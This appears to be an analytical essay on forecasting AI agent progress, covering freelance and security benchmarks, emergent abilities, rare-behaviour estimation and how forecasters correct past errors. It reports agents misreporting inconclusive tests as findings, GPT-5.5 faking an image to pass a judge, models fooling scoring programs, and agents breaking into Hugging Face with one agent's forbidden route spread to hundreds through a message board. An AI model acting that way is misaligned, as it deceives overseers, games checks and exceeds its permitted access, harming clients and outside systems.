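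The two agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed ideas similar to the authors' own, dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets, and reported these inconclusive tests as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

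One of the experiments gave similar results when repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold. Two papers are still a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions and might have preferred their own approach. Nobody had recorded a forecast, so the rejections show where agents were weak but not that they did worse than expected.

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of paid work, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. At the launch in October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (2025) described the best agents as performing "near the floor", with a top score of 2.5%, or 6 acceptable projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5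 led Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* with 15.8%, or 38 projects.

Some of this sixfold improvement came from better elicitation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the testers used stronger scaffolds and added a second agent to criticise the work. They also raised the spending limit per project from $30 to $50, or to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% with the newer scaffolds, so the model still mattered.

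The index also shows that METR's time horizons are a poor guide to freelance work, since agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken people longer. They could do some long jobs in minutes but failed at some short ones, such as transcribing music. Even a perfect score would not mean that agents could replace freelancers, because the projects exclude direct contact with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar point in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* about three tests of paid work, including this one, because their tasks are well defined and largely self-contained.

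Progress in office work may also be more gradual than the jumps seen in security. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on text-based tasks. The results mostly showed steady improvement across many tasks, with little sign of sudden leaps on a few.

### What executives expected

In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might join the workforce that year and materially change companies' output. This prediction is hard to refute because he wrote "might" and didn't say how large a change he meant. Many programmers used agents in 2025, but the company with the doubling target did not reach it until April 2026, and the best agent of October 2025 could complete only one freelance project in forty. If Altman meant a broad change across different kinds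 of work, his forecast was too early.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff on 2 July 2026 that agents had not advanced as quickly as he had expected, according to *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* by Paul and Rozen. He said that over at least the previous four months, development "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", as quoted in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta’s AI agent progress is slower than expected*.

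Zuckerberg had expected progress to speed up, so even rapid progress at a constant rate would have disappointed him. He was also explaining shortcomings in a reorganisation at Meta, and slow technology was a convenient explanation. But as the head of a company investing heavily in AI, he had little reason to understate what agents can do, and Meta had reorganised partly because he expected this speed-up. Nine days after he spoke, OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

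### How quickly trials go out of date

Trials take months to run and analyse, and developers have usually released better models by the end. The participant who described holding back tasks warned that citing METR's slowdown three months later would be a mistake. He was probably right about what AI could do by then. METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index shows how quickly a low score can become outdated.

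An old trial is still a fair test of forecasts about the tools it used. The economists and machine-learning experts predicted how early-2025 AI would affect a particular group of developers, so later models can't make those predictions correct. The same is true of the biology forecasts.

Some obstacles also persist from one generation of tools to the next. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete increased lines of code by 228% but releases by only 10%, while agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. With both kinds of tool, most of the extra code didn't lead to additional releases. Better models could narrow this gap if their code needed less review or if companies trusted them with more of the work that follows coding.

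### Why hacking suits agents better than office work

An agent trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether it has succeeded, because it either gains access or doesn't. Office work often has no such test, and an agent that cannot recognise poor work will have trouble improving it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects, and the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom. A judge had to open the actual 3D model to see that it was malformed.

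Automatic checking also makes repeated attempts more useful. If each attempt at an exploit has a 5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, fifty attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. But someone preparing a contract can't send a client fifty versions to find out which is acceptable. Repetition also helps less when the agent fails for the same reason every time, as the researchers' agents did when they kept revising weak papers.

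Attacks on software also tend to depend less on other people and on unwritten knowledge. A server accepts a valid password from anyone. The developers in METR's trial knew things about their projects that nobody had written down. Organising an event requires guests and suppliers to cooperate, which may be one reason Cotra found progress in logistics only roughly on track. In AISI's test, an agent needed a maintainer's approval to get malicious code into a project, and the maintainer refused.

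These differences explain why agents are better at one kind of work than another, but they don't fully explain why forecasters underestimated progress in security. The forecasters could have accounted for the advantages of automatic checking. The software-repair test SWE-bench Verified also checks answers automatically, yet forecasters overestimated progress on it.

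## Why some gains are hard to predict

Developers can often predict how well a new language model will perform on average, but not when it will acquire a particular skill. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes both patterns. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). But a particular skill can be nearly absent through several increases in size and then appear. The paper compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day.

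### Smooth progress and sudden scores

One example is three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect the largest to score 80%.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, extrapolating from the smaller models alone cannot predict it. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples, including Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this test when its prompt included a single worked example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason.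 Google's larger model, PaLM, later beat chance without the design changes they had proposed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule creates many of the sudden jumps in test scores. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only if all *L* tokens are right. If the errors are independent, the score is about p^L. For a five-token answer, raising *p* from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the score from 3% to 33% to 77%.

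"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by how many digits were wrong, and the sudden jump in performance at larger model sizes became a gradual improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The paper also made image models seem to acquire abilities suddenly by using a strict enough scoring rule.

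Wei and colleagues accepted that strict scoring can disguise gradual gains, but called this an incomplete explanation because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too, since the model gets no credit until it rates the right option above the others. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, a continuous measure, the jumps disappeared. However, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), some jumps remain under continuous measures. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce results that fall into two separate groups.

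The critique explains much of the mystery, but the gains still come as a surprise in practice. Someone who needs a correct sum gains nothing from an answer with four digits right out of five, and a company cares whether an intruder gets in. To use the hidden progress, a forecaster must measure it in advance and work out how it translates into finished tasks. Wei and colleagues found that loss on six of their tasks improved while the scores were still near chance, but they couldn't tell from this when the scores would rise. Two years later, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) still described the research on predicting specific abilities as inconclusive.

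### Thirty-two steps in a row

The same arithmetic applies to an agent's actions. Suppose a task has 32 steps, as AISI's simulated attack on a company network does. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is p^32 and the average number of steps completed is p(1 − p^32)/(1 − p).

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Attempts that finish |
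|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

At 90% per step, ten attempts would all fail about 70% of the time, and a tester who counted only finished attacks might conclude that the agent was far from succeeding. The average number of steps completed shows progress earlier. When the success rate per step is already high, small improvements in it greatly raise the chance of finishing. One version of Mythos Preview finished AISI's attack in 3 of its ten attempts and the other in 6. Under these assumptions, their success rates per step were about 96.3% and 98.4%, a difference of two percentage points that a tester who examined single steps could easily miss.

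Real attacks fit this model less neatly. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 15.6 steps with extended processing time. If the steps had been independent and equally hard, about a fifth of its attempts would have finished and nearly a third would have gone beyond step 22, but its best attempt stopped at step 22. Unless AISI made only a few attempts, some steps were probably much harder than others and stopped Claude repeatedly. Its average reliability would then be a poor guide to when it would finish, because finishing would depend on a few hard steps.

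Independence also fails when an agent can recover from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that newer agents were much better at adapting after an error, whereas older ones tended to repeat the failed action. If an agent succeeds at each step 90% of the time and gets a second, independent try whenever it fails, its success rate per step rises to 99%. Its chance of finishing all 32 steps then rises from 3% to 72%, even though each try still has a 90% chance of success.

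Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a simple version of the step model fitted METR's data fairly well. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. People's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks. Ord thought this might be because people are better at correcting mistakes, but noted that mixing people of different ability would give the same pattern.

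Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that an agent's failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's success curves cannot establish this. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as tasks on which the failure rate declines. Researchers need repeated runs of the same task to tell the two apart.

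METR has repeated runs of agents on the same tasks, and in 83% of cases the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs were independent, that figure would be about 60%. Zhao's analysis is evidence against a declining failure rate for five leading models on METR's original tasks, but only under assumptions that the data can't verify. On the revised tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

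How agents fail affects how predictable their gains are. If they fail at random points, a steady gain in reliability should let them do longer tasks of every kind. If they can instead always do some tasks and never do others, a new model may suddenly master particular tasks, and task length is only a rough guide to which ones.

### What a test leaves unmeasured

A model's score can also rise without any change to its main training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as better prompts, scaffolds, access to tools and choosing the best of several answers. They compared these techniques by estimating how much additional computing power in training would have produced the same gain. For most, it was more than five times the original amount, and for some it was more than twenty. Fine-tuning,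 a short period of further training, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The review by Davidson and colleagues shows why someone who watches only the largest training runs will miss some progress. Many people outside the original developer can add tools or build a better scaffold, even months after the model's release. Davidson and colleagues did no experiments of their own, and the techniques they reviewed helped with different tasks, so multiplying the gains together would be a mistake.

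In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software repair problems from SWE-bench Verified. With a deliberately simple scaffold, the model solved about 33% of them. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. A forecaster who took 33% as the baseline would have started about 29 points below what the model could already do.

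Test results also depend more than they used to on how much computing testers allow. Until late 2025, a larger computing budget rarely changed the results of security tests, because many models lost track of the task or failed to recover from errors. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with Irregular, reports that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved with a limit of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so testers' expenses depend mainly on the number of tasks and repeat attempts.

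AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens substantially lowered its estimates of time horizons. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% horizon on security tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks generally require more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. No model that AISI tested could complete its 32-step attack with a limit below 30 million tokens.

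The token limit also made progress look slower, because newer models gain more from a large budget. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The same correction would shorten AISI's earlier estimate of the doubling time from 4.7 months to a little under three. This is only a rough illustration, because the earlier estimate covers a longer period.

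*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in security, software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Larger token budgets helped substantially on several tests, and newer models usually reached higher scores when they had plenty of tokens. On a set of medical questions, however, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when agents can check their own work.

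In the security tests, McFadyen and colleagues used results from runs in which software checked whether the model had succeeded and showed it the outcome. Office work rarely provides such feedback, so gains on these tests may not extend to it.

A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is a lower bound on what the model could achieve with a larger budget under otherwise identical conditions. Scores can also be too high, because a model may have seen the answers in training or fooled the scoring program. A test with unusually helpful feedback can also overstate how well the model would do elsewhere.

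### Skills that carry over between fields

Forecasters often predict one field at a time, so they may miss progress in another. Exploiting a flaw in a program involves reading unfamiliar code, running software, finding out why an attempt failed and keeping track of a long task. A developer that improves these skills to sell a coding agent also improves the model's ability to attack software. A forecaster who looked only at past security scores would see that improvement only after it had happened.

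Earlier research cited by Pimpale and colleagues supports this indirectly. A single general factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores across tests, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. But the same correlation would appear if larger models received more training in every field, including security. A better test would be to give one of two identical models extra coding practice without any security material, then compare how well the two exploit flaws.

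The general factor also leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained, so a model can still stand out in one field, as Mythos Preview did in security. Transfer from coding and the compounding of many steps may both have contributed to its lead, but the public results can't separate their effects.

Some skills have no past scores to extrapolate because nobody has looked for them. Ganguli and colleagues argue that whole areas of ability can stay unknown until someone gives a model the right input. They found, for example, that models trained to predict text could act as simple recommendation systems with very little adaptation. They also describe a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose makers had given the model a narrow job but whose players found ways to make the model discuss any subject.

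### Rare behaviour and many runs

Unwanted behaviour can go unnoticed in testing simply because it is rare. If it occurs in one run out of 1,000 and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 runs is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 63%

If a behaviour occurs in one run in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 independent runs will not show it. About 3,000 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it. Anthropic found intrusions in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing one in 1,000 independent runs, but a company that did a million runs would expect more than forty.

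Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such behaviour before anyone sees it. They estimate the probability that each query will produce the unwanted output, even when that probability is tiny. If query *i* has probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one occurrence in *n* queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Most of the danger often comes from a few queries with an unusually high probability of triggering harmful behavior. A larger set of queries is likely to contain more extreme ones, and Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises in a regular way as the set grows.

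Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces the output once in 100 million tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 produces it once in 10,000. Neither query would be likely to produce it in a test. But the tenfold increase in queries has halved the number of zeros, from eight to four. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the riskiest of 10,000 queries produces the output once in 100 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 once in ten. These figures are invented, but the method relies on this kind of pattern. It transforms the ten highest probabilities so that the pattern becomes straight, fits a line to them, and extends the line to larger numbers of queries.

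Jones and colleagues used 900 queries seeking dangerous chemical and biological information to predict the risk from 90,000. Of their forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is precise enough to help decide whether a danger is negligible, but not to estimate how many incidents to expect. Across a wider range of settings, the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Its results depend on which ten queries happen to score highest. It also assumes that people will send the same kinds of query after release as the testers did.

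Agents that share information can't be assumed to act independently. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a forbidden route to the internet. If they work separately, one agent finds it on average. There is a 63% chance that at least one does, but the chance that ten or more do is about one in nine million. If the first agent to find it tells the others and half of them follow, there is the same 63% chance of an incident, but it will involve about 500 agents. Something similar happened with OpenAI's message board when one agent's discovery led hundreds of others to join the attack on Hugging Face.

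A test can also reveal less when many of its runs share the same circumstances. Suppose an agent misbehaves whenever a task has a certain defect, and one task in a hundred has it. One run on each of a thousand tasks would almost certainly reveal the problem, but a hundred runs on each of ten tasks would miss it about 90% of the time. A developer could see no misbehavior in the second test, then start a large batch of runs on a defective task and see the agent misbehave in all of them.

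### When the trend itself changes

Forecasts based on past trends fail when developers find a new source of progress. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, companies trained models to reason at length before answering. Earlier forecasts had mostly relied on models that improved through larger training runs on text. Reasoning models could also improve by learning to use computing power better while working on a problem.

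*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits a trend to leading models released before the coding-agent era and compares it with eight later ones. All eight had longer 50% time horizons than the trend predicted. The median horizon was 3.6 times the prediction. That is nearly two extra doublings, which would take about 13 months at the seven-month doubling time METR first estimated. Changes in the tasks and the choice of models may account for part of the gap.

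A single increase in slope would put every later model above the earlier trend line, so eight results above it aren't necessarily eight separate surprises. Reasoning training probably contributed to the change in slope, but companies also improved scaffolds and trained models specifically to use tools. The timing alone can't show how much each contributed.

A change in the growth rate is hard to spot early. Suppose the time horizon starts doubling every four months instead of every seven. After six months, it is only about 1.6 times its value on the old trend, and after a year it is 2.4 times. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from less than half the central estimate to five times it. A forecaster could therefore wait a year for clear evidence from a single model, although several models in a row above the old trend would provide it sooner.

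Forecasters would also make mistakes if they abandoned their trend after every high result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation has worked reasonably well in related fields, such as Moore's law for computer chips, and that the relationship between computing power and AI performance has been surprisingly consistent. The Epoch Capabilities Index also rose at a nearly constant rate after the change in 2024. Trends can be useful for years between breaks, but it is hard to tell from past data when the next break will come.

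### How well a formal forecast did

In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts of agents' test scores for January 2026. They chose their forecasting method after comparing six on past data from 38 models. It first predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date with a straight line, then predicts its test score from that rating with an S-shaped curve. The Elo ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The S-curve allows for slow gains near the bottom and top of a test's score range and fast gains in the middle.

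They made a low forecast for agents with their simple scaffold and a high forecast based on the best published results. The table compares both forecasts with the end-of-2025 scores used to settle the AI Digest survey. The survey's respondents had made their forecasts at about the same time as these two.

| Test | Low forecast | High forecast | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
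| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high forecasts are the fairer ones to score because the results are the best anyone had reported. The formula was 6 points too high on software repair and 16 points too low on security. Its typical (root-mean-square) error was about 12 points, compared with 9.5 in the trials on past data, some of which looked only two months ahead. That is respectable for a forecast of nearly a year, but two tests are too few to establish how accurate the method is.

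The survey respondents erred in the same direction as the formula on both tests, and by slightly more. This suggests that human intuition alone does not explain the underestimate in security. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might progress faster than their method predicted, and that people had put much less effort into getting good results on Cybench than on SWE-bench. Both warnings fit what happened in security. But reasoning training did not simply make every forecast too low, since the formula's forecast for software repair was too high. Its S-curve assumed that scores could eventually reach 100%, whereas the models Epoch AI had run solved only 87% of the SWE-bench problems between them. A practical ceiling near that level would help explain the overestimate.

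On RE-Bench, the survey respondents were far more accurate than the formula, which forecast a score of 0.73 when the result was 1.13. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the formula's forecast might be too low because it relied on scores from METR, which had not tried hard to improve them. They expected agents to reach a score of 1 around December 2026, about a year later than agents actually did. Their 95% interval for that date ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which included the actual date but, at nearly eight years, was too wide to be much help for planning.

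AISI is now working on the narrower problem of using runs with small computing budgets to predict what a model would achieve with a large one. The regular gain from each doubling of tokens should make this easier for tests that contain many tasks. It is much harder for a single long task that no model solves on a small budget, because the small-budget runs may all fail. A model with a 5% chance of success on each small-budget run would fail ten independent runs in a row about 60% of the time, and the tester could not tell from those failures whether it had any chance of success.

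## How forecasters should use this record

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave even odds that AI would be able to replace a leading company's human researchers before 2029. By 10 November he and his co-authors all thought this would probably happen in 2027. Other analysts saw the same year's results and kept their trend lines, or doubted that the results were very relevant to ordinary work.

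### The case for moving forecasts earlier

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give METR's study of Anthropic as the main reason for their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. In August, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

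According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it is 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.24. METR also warns that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look like acceleration. But the estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and progress speeds up further.

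The date also depends on the method. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to predict when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Extending the recent improvement in models' research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027. The earliest and latest dates are well over a year apart, although the forecasters had the same evidence for all of them.

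Cotra moved in the same direction after her forecast failed. In January 2026, she put the year-end time horizon at about 15 hours at the 20th percentile and 40 hours at the 80th. By March, she guessed it would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. She also questioned whether time horizons would still be meaningful at that length. People can divide a year-long software project into shorter pieces, so agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. She expected this to work only partly, because dividing up a project is difficult.

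In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra wrote that she should not necessarily respond to milestones arriving earlier than she had predicted by "mechanically" raising her probabilities of more extreme developments.

The case for earlier dates would lose its main support if Anthropic's next few models improved at the pre-October 2025 rate. Whether AI replaces researchers by 2028 is a less useful test, because the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If companies did slow down, a missed date would be weak evidence against the forecasts.

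### The case for keeping the trend and widening the range

Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen at a nearly constant rate since 2024. On this evidence, a forecaster should extend the recent trend and treat a result like Mythos Preview's as scatter around it. METR's published intervals show how large the scatter can be.

Cotra's January forecast shows how much wider a range might need to be. If the logarithm of her forecast followed a bell curve, her percentiles would imply only about a 1% chance of a horizon over 100 hours. Raising the 80th percentile from 40 hours to 100 while keeping the median at 24 and the curve symmetrical would lower the 20th percentile to about 6 hours. The best model had already reached about 5, so the forecast would then give about a 20% chance of almost no progress all year. A forecaster who doesn't believe that should extend only the upper end of the range,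 which also raises the average.

A run of results above a range published beforehand, or a lasting change in slope, would count against this approach. In security, AISI has already seen two models far exceed both of its trend lines. Trends also can't help predict abilities that haven't begun to improve. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone in 2013 who could have extended speech recognition scores by two years but couldn't have foreseen the rise in reading comprehension after 2016.

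### The case against generalising from tests and incidents

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect it to change the economy slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, cites their work for the argument that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform economies. Regulation, liability and the need to reorganise work can delay adoption however capable the technology is. On this view, an agent's success at breaking into a computer is weak evidence about how soon a hospital will change its record-keeping.

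In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus made a different objection. He praised the care METR had taken over its programming tasks but rejected the premise that the time a person needs for a task measures how hard it is for AI. He also criticised people who used a trend in software to predict progress in all kinds of messy intellectual work. Naam's analysis of OpenAI's research tasks gives this criticism some support, since he found slower growth there than METR's trend implies.

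The scoring of *AI 2027* shows the same gap. Overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, but Second Thoughts points out that AI's contribution to the speed of research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that point. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Revenue is evidence that customers value the tools, but it doesn't measure how much finished work they get from them.

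Strong results on tasks without an automatic check would count against this sceptical view, as would a rise in finished software, or in its number of users, that kept pace with the rise in code. National productivity figures are less decisive for now. As the RAND review notes, electricity took decades to produce measurable gains, so early figures may not show whether a technology will eventually transform the economy.

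METR's finding at Anthropic concerns well-specified tasks, so it is compatible with slow change in most offices. A forecaster can accept the arguments for both faster progress in AI research and slow economic change, but needs to forecast the two separately.

### Does being too slow before justify adding speed now?

A simple rule would be to measure how far past forecasts fell short and raise new ones by the same proportion. The AI Futures Project does something similar. In August it estimated that events were moving at about 75% of the pace of *AI 2027*. It said that a company would prefer AI to its human programmers by mid-2027 at that rate, or by early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo gave this method little weight and set his forecast only one month earlier than his model's.

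Lifland had learned to correct in the opposite direction, toward later dates. His earlier model had predicted superhuman coding by December 2028, but he distrusted it and chose 2030. In August he still thought 2030 was the better forecast, so he moved his new forecast later too, though by less. Three months later, METR's findings persuaded him that AI would probably replace researchers in 2027. A correction that is right on average can still move a forecast in the wrong direction just before the evidence changes.

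Past errors contain less independent information than a long list of them suggests. Forecasters often start from the same outdated results, and the RAND review adds that they share social networks and incentives with AI companies, which can lead to the same mistakes. If *n* forecasting errors have equal spread and each pair has a correlation of *r*, they tell us as much about the average error as

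n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five errors are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth fewer than two.

Some forecasts were too low because they started from too low a figure. Forecasters should correct this by raising the starting point once and leaving the growth rate alone. Suppose the best published time horizon is 1.5 hours, but a company already has a model with a horizon of 3 hours, and horizons double three times a year. A forecaster who starts from 1.5 hours will predict 12 hours after a year, when the true figure will be 24. If she then concludes that horizons double four times a year, and starts her next forecast from the correct 24 hours, she will predict 384 hours for the following year, when the true figure will be 192.

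Such gaps are hard for outsiders to see. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration under way at the time. Forecasters could correct this kind of error more precisely with better information about unreleased models than with any general multiplier.

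Many forecasters have also revised their views already. Cotra's March guess was more than four times her January median, and the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in both April and November. Adding another 15% to those new forecasts because the old ones were low would count the same evidence twice. Other revisions went the opposite way. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* says analysts came to expect slower gains after learning that more than two-thirds of reasoning models' improvement came from extra thinking time, which companies could not keep increasing so quickly without more chips.

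Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that past failures of prediction matter less than what happens next, and that people making large revisions in November should have made many of them months earlier. He also worries that some are overreacting, and puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. A small error in the growth rate of an exponential can shift the forecast date a long way, so he advises planning for both early and late arrival.

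### Correcting a forecast of 20 points

Suppose an agent scores 50% on a test and a forecaster expects it to gain 20 points in a year. If she uses the AI Digest survey of 2025 to correct her forecast, the correction will depend on which of the survey's tests she thinks hers resembles.

| Past forecasts used | Multiplier | Corrected gain | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five tests | 1.15 | 23 points | 73% |
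| Cybench, the security test | 1.7 | 34 points | 84% |
| Four tests without Cybench | 1.04 | 21 points | 71% |
| The same four, with post-o3 baselines | 0.96 | 19 points | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test | 0.8 | 16 points | 66% |

Even the average for all five tests is uncertain. Based on the spread of the five ratios, the 95% interval for the multiplier is about 0.8 to 1.7 if the errors are independent, and wider if they are correlated. That range includes 1, so the survey is compatible with no general bias.

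Multiplying points also fails near the top of a scale. For a forecast that a score will rise 20 points from 75% to 95%, multiplying the gain by 1.7 gives 109%. Forecasters can avoid this by multiplying the gain in the logarithm of the odds of success instead. This raises the 95% forecast to just under 99%, and raises the earlier 70% forecast to 81% instead of 84%.

If the new test is in security, 1.7 is the natural multiplier, but it comes from one test in one year. A common remedy is to apply only part of the correction. If *b* is the size of consistent bias that the forecaster considered plausible beforehand and *e* is the usual random error on a single test, the share to apply is

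b² / (b² + e²)

where both are standard deviations of the logarithm of the ratio. With *b* at 0.15 and *e* at 0.30, the share is one-fifth, so the multiplier falls from 1.7 to 1.7^0.2, or about 1.11. The corrected gain is then 22 points. These values are only an illustration. AISI's results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are further evidence that people underestimated security skills, so a larger correction would be reasonable there.

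Forecasters should apply the correction only to security. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that agents' 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of only 4, but this large error concerned only the easily checked tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a third to half as long as on METR's. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore have a horizon of 240 hours on the easily checked tasks and only 4 to 6 hours on the typical ones.

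Office work resembles hacking even less than those company tasks do. Forecasters expected AI to help more than it did in METR's programming trial and Active Site's biology trial, so someone correcting a similar forecast about AI assistance at work would have to lower it. But two trials are also too few to establish a reliable multiplier.

### Forecasts of general AI

The scored forecasts are an even weaker basis for correcting predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. No AGI prediction has yet resolved in a way that lets anyone measure the bias in such predictions. The RAND review cites an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI. That analysis could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. Language models drafted most of the review's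 text, which researchers directed and checked.

How forecasters define the milestone can change the predicted date far more than any correction for past errors. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Experts may also tend to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, although the evidence for this is limited.

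Prediction markets react faster than surveys but have trouble with distant questions, since traders' money stays tied up until the answer is known. Market questions also need narrow definitions to be answerable, and an easier target produces an earlier date. Models that start from computing power make their assumptions explicit, but modest changes to some of those assumptions can shift the result by decades. Independent researchers have not systematically reproduced the most influential of these models. A forecaster's good record of predicting test scores a year ahead doesn't solve these problems.

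### Predictions recorded before testing

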